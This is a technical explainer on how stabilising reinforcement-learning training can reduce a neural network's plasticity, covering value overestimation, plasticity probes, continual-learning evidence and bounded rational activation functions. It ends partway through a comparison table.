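# The trade-off between training stability and plasticity in neural networks

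## How reinforcement learning trains a network, and how the training fails

Training is stable when a neural network's losses, gradients and value estimates stay bounded. Plasticity is the network's ability to fit new targets from its current weights within a given number of updates. The two sometimes conflict in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Training often diverges, so practitioners add components to stabilize it, and some of these components make the network slower to learn new targets.

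### Units, weights and activation functions

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. This sum is called the pre-activation, and an activation function turns it into the unit's output.

According to *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (Surdej, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), ReLU (rectified linear unit) and tanh are the most common activation functions in reinforcement learning. ReLU leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and returns zero for a negative one. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and no constant, inputs of 3 and 1 give a pre-activation of 5, which ReLU leaves at 5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give −1, which ReLU changes to 0. ReLU's output has no upper limit, so large weights can produce very large outputs, and several such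 layers in a row multiply the effect. Tanh maps every pre-activation into the range from −1 to 1. The usual measure of how large the weights have become is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, in the simplest case the squared difference between the network's output and a target. The gradient gives the direction to move each weight, and the learning rate sets how far. In supervised learning, such as labelling photographs, the targets are fixed before training starts. Reinforcement learning has no fixed targets, which causes most of its problems.

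### Policies, values and the temporal-difference update

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard reinforcement learning setting. At each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The agent tries to achieve a high return, which is the discounted sum of its future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

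A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. The version used most below, Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s. The true values are unknown in advance, so a neural network estimates them. When a separate network represents the policy, it is called the actor and the value network is called the critic.

The critic could wait until an episode ends, add up the rewards and use the total as its target. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, where its policy would choose action a′. The target is then

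target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

and the update to the weights w is

w ← w + α × (target − Q(s, a)) × ∇Q(s, a)

where α is the learning rate and ∇Q(s, a) is the gradient of the estimate with respect to the weights. If the critic puts Q(s, a) at 5 and Q(s′, a′) at 6, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the update nudges the estimate of 5 upwards. Only the 1 in that target came from the environment. The other 5.4 is the critic's own opinion of the next state. Learning from a target of this kind is bootstrapping.

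Most of the agents discussed here also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which each update draws a random batch. Consecutive transitions in a game tend to be similar, and drawing at random breaks up that correlation. The buffer also lets the agent use each transition many times. The drawback is that the buffer holds data from older policies, while the critic has to estimate values for the current one. Learning about one policy from data generated by another is called off-policy learning.

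### The algorithms and the test suites

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN (deep Q-network), which trains one network to estimate the value of every available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Rainbow, from Hessel and colleagues, adds six extensions to DQN, including training targets that sum several real rewards before adding the network's own estimate of later ones. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains an actor to choose actions that a critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping those choices random enough to explore. SAC handles continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, whereas DQN and Rainbow need a small set of discrete actions.

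The test suites divide the same way. Atari is a set of old video games, usually 57, played with discrete joystick actions. Researchers normalise the scores so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert's average. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated bodies to balance, swing or run, from a single pendulum to a humanoid with 21 joints. Nearly all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000. The suite is still a standard benchmark in *V-Simba* (2026), which lists tasks with 1 to 38 action dimensions. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced MetaWorld, a set of 50 manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, for one simulated robot arm.

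### How an overestimate grows

Value estimates tend to be too high because the agent builds its targets from the action with the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 10, and the critic's estimate of each is off by 1, up or down with equal chance. At least one estimate is 11 in three cases out of four, so the higher of the two, which the agent uses for its target, averages 10.5. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) state more generally that the expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations. SAC has the same problem because its actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are too high. SAC usually counters this by training two critics and using the lower estimate.

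If the critic stored each state's value separately in a table, a biased target would do limited harm, because the discount would shrink the error each time it passed from one state to the one before. In a network, however, raising the estimate for one state tends to raise the estimates for similar states, which usually include the next state.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with a two-state example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised. State A always leads to state B. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The "network" has a single weight w and estimates A at w and B at 2w. Start with w = 10, take γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and update only on the step from A to B:

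| Update | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Target for A (0.9 × B) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 18.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 10.80 | 21.60 | 19.44 | 8.64 |
| 3 | 11.66 | 23.33 | 21.00 | 9.33 |

Each update moves the estimated value of A towards its target but also pushes the target further away. The weight grows by 8% with each update, reaching about 21.6 after ten updates and about 22,000 after a hundred, even though the true value of every state is zero. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

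Whether the estimates keep growing depends on how much the next state's estimate changes when the first one's does. Here it changes twice as much, and 2 × 0.9 is more than 1, so the estimates keep growing. If both changed by the same amount, the growth would level off. Chen and colleagues analyse that case for a transition with a positive reward r on which the network keeps choosing the same action, and find that the estimate climbs to r/(1 − γ) and stops. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 100, which is badly wrong if the agent can collect the reward only once.

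The runaway case can occur when training combines a function approximator that generalises across states, bootstrapped targets, and off-policy data that leaves B's own estimate uncorrected. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad. Giving up off-policy data does not fully solve the problem, since the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points to an example of divergence in on-policy learning.

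Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often this happens in real networks by running 336 configurations of DQN-style agents on 57 Atari games, three times each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100, and they counted any run whose estimates passed that bound as "soft divergence". Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which computes its targets from the network it is updating. It was much less common with less bootstrapping, falling from 94% of plain Q-learning runs when the target included one real reward to 21% when it included ten.

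However, no run showed the unbounded divergence that textbooks describe. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. With a second adjustable parameter, the values in the two-state example also grow very large before settling at zero. Runs with unrealistic values still tended to play worse. Under plain Q-learning, larger networks overshot more often than small ones (67% of runs against 53%), yet the best scores came from the larger networks.

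### More updates per environment step

The update-to-data ratio, or replay ratio, is the number of gradient updates per environment step. Van Hasselt and colleagues used a low ratio of one update for every four agent steps. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy algorithms keep the ratio at or below 1, while recent work favours ratios of around 20. A high ratio is meant to extract more learning from each step, which is useful when data are hard to collect, as they are on a physical robot.

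In the two-state example, too many updates on A per environment step make the error grow. Suppose B ends the episode with no reward, and the agent makes one corrective update on B per environment step. That update pulls B's estimated value towards zero, multiplying w by 0.6. With one update on A in between, w changes by a factor of 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, and the error shrinks towards zero. With ten, the factor is about 2.16 × 0.6, or 1.3, so the error grows by 30% with every environment step. The example exaggerates the problem for experience already in the buffer, since the agent would replay B's transition as well, but it is fairly accurate for experience the agent has yet to collect.

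Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) point out in *MAD-TD* that the target uses the action the current policy would take in the next state, and the buffer may contain no example of that action. The critic's estimate for it still goes into the target, and nothing corrects the estimate until the agent tries the action. They trained an actor-critic agent to make a simulated dog walk. The critic's error was larger on the current policy's actions than on held-out data from the buffer, and overestimation grew as the ratio rose from 1 to 8 to 16. The values did not diverge permanently, because new data kept arriving, but early overestimates took a long time to fade.

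Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, tested an extreme case of this. They gave a SAC agent 1,000 random samples from a simple task, spinning an object with a mechanical finger, and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on those samples alone before continuing training as usual. The value estimates began at a sensible level and then diverged, even for state-action pairs in the buffer. The longer this priming lasted, the larger the values became and the longer the agent took to start learning. Adding a term that held the actor close to the actions in the buffer greatly reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it, which supports untried actions as a partial explanation. They suspect that Adam, the standard optimiser, also contributes, because its momentum from past gradients keeps pushing estimates in the direction they were already moving.

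They acknowledge that this priming is an artificial worst case, but they also saw values diverge in normal training on a humanoid running task at 32 updates per step. This happened at arbitrary points in the run, not only near the start. The critic's loss on its own training data became very large at the same time. Overfitting alone does not easily explain this, since an overfitted critic would have a low loss on that data.

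Such failures occur more easily on some suites than on others. Surdej and colleagues tested networks with trainable activation functions and found that overestimation on DeepMind Control rose with the update-to-data ratio. At a ratio of 10, activations exploded on several MetaWorld tasks, but they saw none explode on Atari, even at a ratio of 32. A result about stability from one suite may therefore not hold on another.

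### Changing data on a single task

All of this can happen while the task stays the same. The rules of an Atari game never change, but the data do, because what the agent sees depends on its policy. A humanoid that cannot yet stand produces data about falling over. Once it can walk, it reaches states that were absent from its early experience. Small errors in the agent's value estimates can also change the data. If two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, an error of 0.2 in one estimate can change which action the agent chooses, and therefore what experience it collects next.

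The targets move too, even for a fixed batch of data, because every update to the critic changes the estimates used to compute the next targets. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes divergence to the fact that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective. Some of this movement is necessary, because the correct values rise as the agent improves. On a DeepMind Control task with γ = 0.99, they are near 0 for an agent that earns almost nothing and near 100 for one that earns close to the full reward at every step. The critic has to track this rise, but it has no sure way to distinguish a real improvement from an overestimate.

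Practitioners stabilise this process with bounded activation functions, normalisation layers that rescale a layer's values, target networks that compute bootstrapped targets from a delayed copy of the critic, and KL penalties that discourage a policy from moving away from a reference. Each of these methods restrains some change in the network or its targets, so it may also reduce the plasticity the network needs to keep refitting.

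## What plasticity and stability mean, and how each is measured

### Two meanings of stability

"Stability" has two meanings in this research. One is training stability, the property described so far, which researchers check by logging losses, gradients and value estimates. When rewards have a known maximum, they can also compare the value estimates with the highest value possible, as van Hasselt and colleagues did on Atari.

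In continual learning, where a network trains on a stream of tasks or data whose distribution changes, "stability" usually means retention, which is keeping performance on earlier tasks after learning later ones. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) uses the word this way. Experimenters measure retention by retesting the network on an earlier task.

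This usage comes from the stability-plasticity dilemma, for which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) cites papers by Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg from 1987 and 1988. The dilemma is that a learning system has to adapt to significant new events without losing what it already knows. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this kind of loss in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. It learned the new problems without difficulty and its error fell steadily, so the training was stable even though the network forgot the old problems.

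Retention and plasticity conflict almost by definition, because any weight that changes to suit a new task may be one that an old task depends on. Training stability has no such built-in conflict with plasticity. A network whose value estimates have diverged is poorly placed to learn something new, and it takes experiments to find out whether the components that prevent divergence also slow learning. From here on, "stability" means training stability, and retention is always called "retention".

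### Measuring plasticity with a probe task

The most direct way to measure plasticity is to give the network something new to learn and see how far it gets. The experimenter pauses training, copies the network, and trains the copy on a probe task for a fixed number of updates, T. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, define plasticity as the fraction of the initial loss that these updates remove:

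plasticity = (loss before − loss after T updates) / loss before

A network that cuts its probe loss from 0.50 to 0.05 scores 0.9, and one that cuts it only to 0.40 scores 0.2. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same formula under the name "k-step gain". The score depends on the probe task, the optimiser and T, so it is mainly useful for comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training.

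For their probe task, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, wanted targets that would require the network to change its predictions in arbitrary directions. To generate them, they multiplied the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network of the same architecture by 100,000 and applied the sine function. The multiplication magnifies tiny differences between inputs, so the sines look like random numbers between −1 and 1. Every 5,000 training steps, they paused a DQN agent, trained a copy of its network on ten such random functions for 2,000 steps each, and recorded the final losses.

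An agent's value estimates drift away from zero as it learns to collect reward, but a fresh network's outputs start near zero, so targets centred on zero would favour the fresh network. Lyle and colleagues corrected for this by adding the network's own average prediction to every target.

This single offset works badly when the predictions are spread out. Suppose a critic predicts a value of 20 for half the states and 80 for the rest. The average is 50, so every target lies between 49 and 51, and the critic starts with an error of about 30 on every state. Its mean squared error is about 900, compared with roughly 0.5 for a fresh network. Before it can fit the random part of the targets, the critic has to unlearn the difference between good and bad states that it was supposed to learn. Dividing by the initial loss does not solve the problem, because a critic that cut its loss from 900 to 9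 would score 0.99 while still being far from fitting the probe.

Bordne and Biedenkapp, who needed a probe for agents training in noisy environments, gave each prediction its own offset. The target for an input x is

target = current prediction for x + sin(ε)

where ε is a random angle between 0 and 2π, drawn separately for each input. The squared sine of a random angle averages 0.5, so every network starts the probe with a loss of about 0.5, whatever its predictions look like. The idea has a precedent in Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, who probed one agent with fixed-size perturbations of its current outputs.

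The correction makes checkpoints comparable, but all the targets now lie within 1 of the current predictions, so the probe only measures how easily a network can make small changes to its predictions. A critic whose agent has just discovered a much better strategy has to change its estimates a lot, and a good score on the corrected probe does not guarantee that it can.

### Fitting, generalising and expressivity

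These probes measure only how well a network fits its training data, because the targets are random and there is no pattern to carry over to unseen inputs. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, treat trainability (fitting new data) and generalisability (doing well on unseen data) as two aspects of plasticity. A network can lose generalisability while remaining trainable. They cite Ash and Adams (2020), who found that networks that started from pre-trained weights converged faster but generalised worse.

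Reinforcement learning studies mostly measure how well a network can fit new data, partly because an agent's experience has no natural split into training and test data. This report also uses "plasticity" to mean the ability to fit new data. Image-classification studies, however, often report test accuracy, which drops if a network gets worse at either fitting or generalizing.

Plasticity also differs from expressivity, the range of functions that an architecture can represent under some setting of its weights. A network without activation functions can represent only linear functions, however long it trains. Lyle and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a billion-parameter network may be able to represent a rich class of functions but still be impossible to train because all its units have saturated. A saturated unit operates where its activation function is flat, so almost no gradient passes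 through it. Comparing the trained network with a newly initialized one of the same architecture usually distinguishes lost plasticity from limited expressivity. If only the trained network fails the probe, it has lost plasticity, but if both fail, the architecture may be too limited or T too small.

The two are harder to tell apart when units become linear. A ReLU unit whose pre-activation is positive for every input acts as a linear unit. Gradients pass through it normally, but a network with many such units behaves like a simpler architecture. Lyle and colleagues (2024) call these "zombie units" and count them among the ways networks lose plasticity.

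### A lasting loss or a temporary limit

A stabiliser can lower the probe score while it is applied, but the network has lost plasticity only if the score stays low after the stabiliser is removed. This loss can be temporary, because a network can enter a region of weight space where optimisation is slow and later leave it (Lyle et al., 2024).

Two networks can both score close to zero on the probe. Suppose one has a learning rate a thousand times too small, so its weights hardly move in 2,000 updates. This network hasn't lost plasticity, because it learns as fast as any other network with those weights once the experimenter restores the normal learning rate.

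The other network has lost plasticity. Its learning rate is normal, but nearly all its ReLU units are dead, meaning their pre-activations are negative for every input. A dead unit outputs zero, and the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero. Raising the learning rate a thousandfold doesn't help, because the gradient it multiplies is zero. The unit recovers only if its inputs shift enough to make some pre-activation positive, or if someone resets its weights.

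The probe can fail to distinguish these cases, depending on how the experimenter runs it. Lyle and colleagues used the same optimiser for the probe as for the main task and measured loss of plasticity as the change in score since initialisation. With a constant but tiny learning rate, every checkpoint would score badly, including the initial one, so the measured loss of plasticity would correctly be near zero. If the learning rate shrank during training, however, the score would fall even if the weights were as trainable as they were at initialisation. An experimenter therefore needs to probe a network both with and without a stabiliser to tell whether the stabiliser has damaged it.

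### Memorising reshuffled labels

A common way to induce loss of plasticity is to train a network to memorise successive sets of random labels. The experimenter randomly labels a set of images, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST or the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and trains the network on them. The experimenter then draws new random labels for the same images and continues training from the current weights. Every labelling is about equally hard for a freshly initialised network, so if the trained network does worse on the fiftieth than on the first, the decline comes from changes in the network rather than from harder tasks.

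In 2023 Lyle and colleagues ran this test on MNIST with a small network and the Adam optimiser. Training soon diverged. Most of the ReLU units saturated, and the network achieved only trivial performance on a task that a newly initialised one could solve perfectly. The cause was the way Adam sets its step size, dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the second average adapts much more slowly. When the labels change, the loss and its gradients suddenly jump. If the gradient becomes a hundred times larger and stays there, the numerator catches up within about ten steps while the denominator lags behind, and the updates grow to roughly 6.5 times their normal size. Making the second average adapt faster and enlarging a small constant in the denominator stabilised the optimiser and preserved the network's plasticity,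 so in this case instability had caused the loss of plasticity.

According to the 2024 paper by Lyle and colleagues, after a relabelling the network first has to erase its confident but wrong answers. During this phase, the updates tend to push a first-layer unit's pre-activation up for every image or down for every image. Because the steps are large, many units end up dead or linear. Some recover later, once the network starts to tell the images apart under their new labels.

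The benchmark is harsher than most real problems, since all the labels change at once. Lyle and colleagues varied the size of the change on CIFAR-10 by redrawing between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, redrawing smaller fractions more often to keep the total number of changes the same. Redrawing 1% at a time did little harm, but 10% was enough to cause a rapid decline. Liu and Mou instead gradually blended each old label into an even spread over all the classes, then blended that into the new label. They found that gradual changes substantially reduced the loss of plasticity across four benchmarks, and they suggest that standard benchmarks may exaggerate its severity. Reinforcement learning falls between abrupt and gradual change, because a critic's targets drift a little with ordinary updates but can jump when the agent refreshes its target network.

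### Indirect signs

Probing takes many extra updates per measurement, so researchers often report quantities that they can compute from the network without training it further.

The simplest measure is the share of dormant units. For each unit, the experimenter averages the size of its output over many inputs and divides by the average for its layer. The unit is dormant if the result falls below a threshold such as 0.01. For example, a unit that averages 0.002 in a layer that averages 0.5 scores 0.004, so it is dormant. This measure suits ReLU better than tanh, because a tanh unit stuck near 1 has a large output and counts as active even though almost no gradient passes through it.

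Feature rank measures how varied the outputs of the last hidden layer are. The experimenter records those outputs for many inputs, arranges them in a matrix and computes its singular values, which give the amount of variation in each independent direction. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of their sum and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

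The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a matrix with one row and one column per input. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f is the network's output. When the network makes a small update on x, its output for x′ changes by approximately the learning rate times the error on x times K(x, x′). In the two-state example from the previous section, the gradients are 1 for state A and 2 for state B, so K(A, A) is 1 and K(A, B) is 2. This is why each update on A moved B's estimate twice as far. The whole matrix has rank 1, which means that the network cannot change one estimate independently of the other. In 2024 Lyle and colleagues compared three networks that had lost plasticity in different settings, and all three had NTKs close to this kind of low-rank structure.

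None of these signs is reliable enough to replace a probe. Wang and colleagues trained small networks on long sequences of tasks, saved well over a hundred checkpoints per run, and counted how often each sign correctly picked the more plastic of two checkpoints. The results for a single probe update were:

| Sign | Slowly changing regression | MNIST with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 34.6% |
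| Effective rank of features | 69.8% | 85.8% |
| NTK rank | 76.5% | not measured |
| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 90.6% |

The share of active units did worse on MNIST than guessing, which would be right about half the time, although the scoring counts ties as errors. Optimization readiness, the authors' own measure, combines the strength of the gradient on the new task with its consistency across batches. Its high score is less surprising given that it uses the new task's labels, so computing it is close to taking the first step of the probe.

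The other signs do not depend on the labels, and Wang and colleagues prove that they can therefore be completely misleading. With 100 inputs, their construction gives a network with an effective rank of 98. Its hidden units distinguish 98 of the inputs perfectly but do not respond to the other two, and the new task is to change the output for only those two. The gradient is zero, so the network learns nothing at any learning rate. A wide enough network with random weights, however, removes nearly all the loss in one step with high probability. The example is artificial, but it shows that a high rank does not guarantee high plasticity.

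The signs also behave inconsistently. Lyle and colleagues trained 128 DQN agents in 2023 and found that larger weights were associated with greater loss of plasticity when the observations were CIFAR-10 images, but with slightly less when they were MNIST digits. The correlations for feature rank and inactive units changed sign with the reward structure. *Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) tested several signs on a sequence of 3,000 image-classification tasks. After the general trend over the sequence was removed, the correlation with accuracy on the next ten tasks was 0.03 for dormant units, 0.05 for weight norm, and 0.09 for Cheng's own measure, which is based on gradients for synthetic images with random labels. Even the highest of these correlations explains less than 1% of the remaining variation. Signs like these can help explain how a network lost plasticity once a probe has shown that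 it did.

### A definition based on information

Abel and colleagues define plasticity without reference to weights or losses. For them, an agent's plasticity is the amount of influence that its observations have on its actions. In the simplest case, they add up over time how many bits the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what earlier actions already reveal:

plasticity = Σᵢ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

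where O stands for observations, A for actions and I for mutual information. Their full definition, which they call generalised directed information, allows any two stretches of time. Swapping observations and actions gives empowerment, the agent's influence on what it later observes. Abel and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sum of the two over the same stretches of time, so an agent cannot maximise both at once.

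Plasticity under this definition is different from the ability to fit new targets. Suppose a light turns on or off at random, and an agent with fixed weights presses one button when it is on and another when it is off. The agent has one bit of plasticity per step, although it never learns anything. In a fully deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, however well it learns. Abel and colleagues suggest that a variant based on the agent's internal state could account for the stability-plasticity dilemma, but leave it for future work.

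*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) derives a way to compute policies that maximise a closely related quantity and tests it in very small environments. The agent chose a room that moved it at random over one where it could move freely. That choice makes sense for maximising the influence of observations on actions, but it has little to do with whether a critic can keep fitting its targets as they change.

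### Evidence that networks lose plasticity

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest early demonstration of plasticity loss in reinforcement learning. Value-based agents trained on a repeating sequence of Atari games lost the ability to learn good policies. As training went on, fewer units were active and the gradients shrank.

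An agent's score can fall for reasons other than lost plasticity, such as poor exploration or diverging values. To avoid this, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used supervised learning in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of 2,000 tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, with 600 training images and 100 test images of each. It made 250 passes through the training images before moving to a new pair, keeping all its weights except those of the output layer. The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder on average. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about the accuracy of a linear network.

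The learning rate affected how soon the decline began. At 0.01, the network did best on the first two tasks and then fell below the linear baseline. At lower rates, accuracy rose at first, then fell, and ended only slightly above the baseline. At 0.1, training diverged after a few tasks. So the network could lose most of its advantage over a linear one without diverging, and a lower learning rate delayed the loss but did not prevent it. The team saw similar declines with many architectures and optimisers, and one member independently reproduced the main result. They proposed a remedy, continual backpropagation, which repeatedly reinitialises a few little-used units. The team measured accuracy on test images, so part of the decline may reflect worse generalisation rather than worse fitting.

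These networks were small, but in 2023 Lyle and colleagues widened an image network until it filled a single GPU's memory, and it still lost some plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues have since tested language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts words into vectors. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle. They averaged the copy's loss on held-out Vietnamese text during this training, so a lower figure meant faster learning. They reset the optimiser at the start of every task so that any decline would come from the weights.

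At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because other languages had taught them something useful. Later, every model got worse. The decline began immediately after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues summarised the pattern with a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

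where T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

Those predictions go well beyond the data, since the largest model in the study had 314 million parameters and two of the eight models fit the curve poorly. The effects are also small. The largest model's early improvement was just over 1.5%, and the researchers had to smooth their measurements to find the turning points. Their measure also differs from the fraction of loss removed because it includes the loss at the start of the probe. A model that had become a worse starting point for Vietnamese would therefore score worse even if it improved just as much during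 the probe.

To test whether abrupt task changes cause the problem, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained models of their three smallest sizes on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too. After 475 billion tokens of mixed training, the 27-million-parameter model was worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first probe, a decline that took 320 billion tokens when the languages came one at a time. The later decline fits Liu and Mou's finding that gradual change reduces the loss of plasticity, but the experiment also shows that a network can lose plasticity without any change of task.

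The indirect signs tracked plasticity loss no better here than in smaller networks. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three examined in detail, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its probe results kept getting worse.

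## Activation functions with bounded output

Limiting the output of every unit, as tanh does, is one way to stop a network's outputs from growing. But tanh saturates when the pre-activation is far from zero. Its slope falls from 0.42 at a pre-activation of 1 to about 0.0002 at 5, and the gradient for the unit's incoming weights shrinks in proportion. ReLU avoids this for positive pre-activations, where its slope is always 1, but it does not limit the output.

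Surdej and colleagues studied this trade-off using activation functions that change shape during training. When they bounded the output of these functions, agents controlling simulated robots trained more stably, but an image classifier lost plasticity sooner. This is the most direct evidence that stabilising training can reduce plasticity, although several results in the same paper don't fit the pattern.

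### Rational activation functions

A rational function is one polynomial divided by another. Delfosse, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Rational Activations to Boost Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used rational functions as activation functions and trained their coefficients along with the network's weights:

f(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + aₙxⁿ) / (1 + |b₁x + … + bₘxᵐ|)

The absolute value keeps the denominator at 1 or more, so the function never divides by zero. With n = 5 and m = 4, each function has ten coefficients, and all the units in a layer share them.

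Delfosse and colleagues argued that an agent's data keep changing, so its activation functions should be able to change too. They trained DQN on 15 Atari games, five times each. The agent beat the human score on 3 games with Leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of a flat zero, and on 11 with trainable rational functions. They also trained new agents with frozen copies of the functions one agent had learned. The frozen functions helped, but trainable ones did better on games whose inputs change during play. Rational functions also reduced overestimation at least as much as Double DQN, an algorithm designed for that purpose.

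On Atari, the more flexible function improved both scores and value estimates. Delfosse and colleagues use "neural plasticity" to mean the function's adjustable shape. They did not measure how well a trained network fits new targets.

Rational functions also have a theoretical advantage in expressivity. In *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages*, Tang and Townsend (2026) prove that a rational network can approximate any network with standard smooth activations to within an error ε, with an increase in size that grows only as a power of log log(1/ε). They also prove that, to approximate some rational functions, a smooth network with bounded weights must grow at least as fast as log(1/ε). Cutting the error from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles log(1/ε) but adds only a constant to log log(1/ε).

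### How the outputs explode

Surdej and colleagues used a smaller version, with n = 3 and m = 2, and took the absolute value of each term in the denominator separately:

f(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³) / (1 + |b₁x| + |b₂x²|)

For large inputs, the highest powers dominate and the function is close to the straight line (a₃/|b₂|)x. Delfosse and colleagues gave the numerator the higher power so that a layer could pass its input through unchanged when that is useful. But the function approaches this line only if b₂ stays away from zero. If b₁ and b₂ both shrink to zero, the denominator is always 1 and the output grows with the cube of the input.

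This happened in SAC critics trained at ten updates per environment step. After about 650,000 steps on Sweep, a MetaWorld task, the critic's second hidden layer had learned the function

f(x) = 3.86x³ + 123x² − 375x − 1114

with both denominator coefficients at zero. A pre-activation of 10 gives an output of 11,296.

Surdej and colleagues trace the explosion to a loop that starts with MetaWorld's large rewards, which produce large losses and therefore large gradients. These gradients make the coefficients grow, and larger coefficients produce larger outputs, which increase the loss again. The loop is so fast once the denominator has collapsed because the gradient for a₃ contains a factor of x³, so a pre-activation of 10 multiplies it by 1,000. Gradients passed to earlier layers are also multiplied by the function's slope, which is 3,243 at that point, compared with 1 for ReLU. The critic's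 inflated outputs also enter its own bootstrapped targets. On MetaWorld, the gradients for the coefficients grew rapidly and without limit, whether or not the agent used resets, which periodically replace trained weights with fresh ones.

### The constrained version

To prevent this, Surdej and colleagues added a term to the denominator and removed the constant from the numerator:

f(x) = (a₁x + … + aₙxⁿ) / (1 + |b₁x| + … + |bₘxᵐ| + |x/c|^d), with d = n + 1

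The new term has no trainable coefficient, so training cannot shrink it to zero. With n = 3, d is 4, and for large positive inputs the function is close to

a₃x³ / (x/c)⁴ = a₃c⁴ / x

which tends to zero as x grows. The same happens for large negative inputs. The denominator never falls below 1, so the output has a finite maximum, although large numerator coefficients can still make that maximum high.

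Removing a₀ makes the output zero when the input is zero, as with ReLU and tanh. If a₀ is kept, the output at zero is a₀ itself, because the denominator there is exactly 1. In the Sweep critic above, every unit with a pre-activation of zero therefore outputs −1,114. When Surdej and colleagues put a₀ back into the constrained version, overestimation rose on both suites, and scores fell markedly on MetaWorld and slightly on DeepMind Control.

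They also give the coefficients of two constrained functions learned by networks that were memorising reshuffled MNIST labels. One network had weight decay on its activation coefficients, which pulls each coefficient slightly towards zero at every update. With c = 2, the functions are:

- without weight decay: (0.015x³ + 1.38x² + 0.016x) / (1 + |7.49x| + 87x² + |x/2|⁴)
- with weight decay: (−0.24x³ − 0.05x² + 1.14x) / (1 + |x/2|⁴)

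| | Original (Sweep critic) | Constrained | Constrained, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
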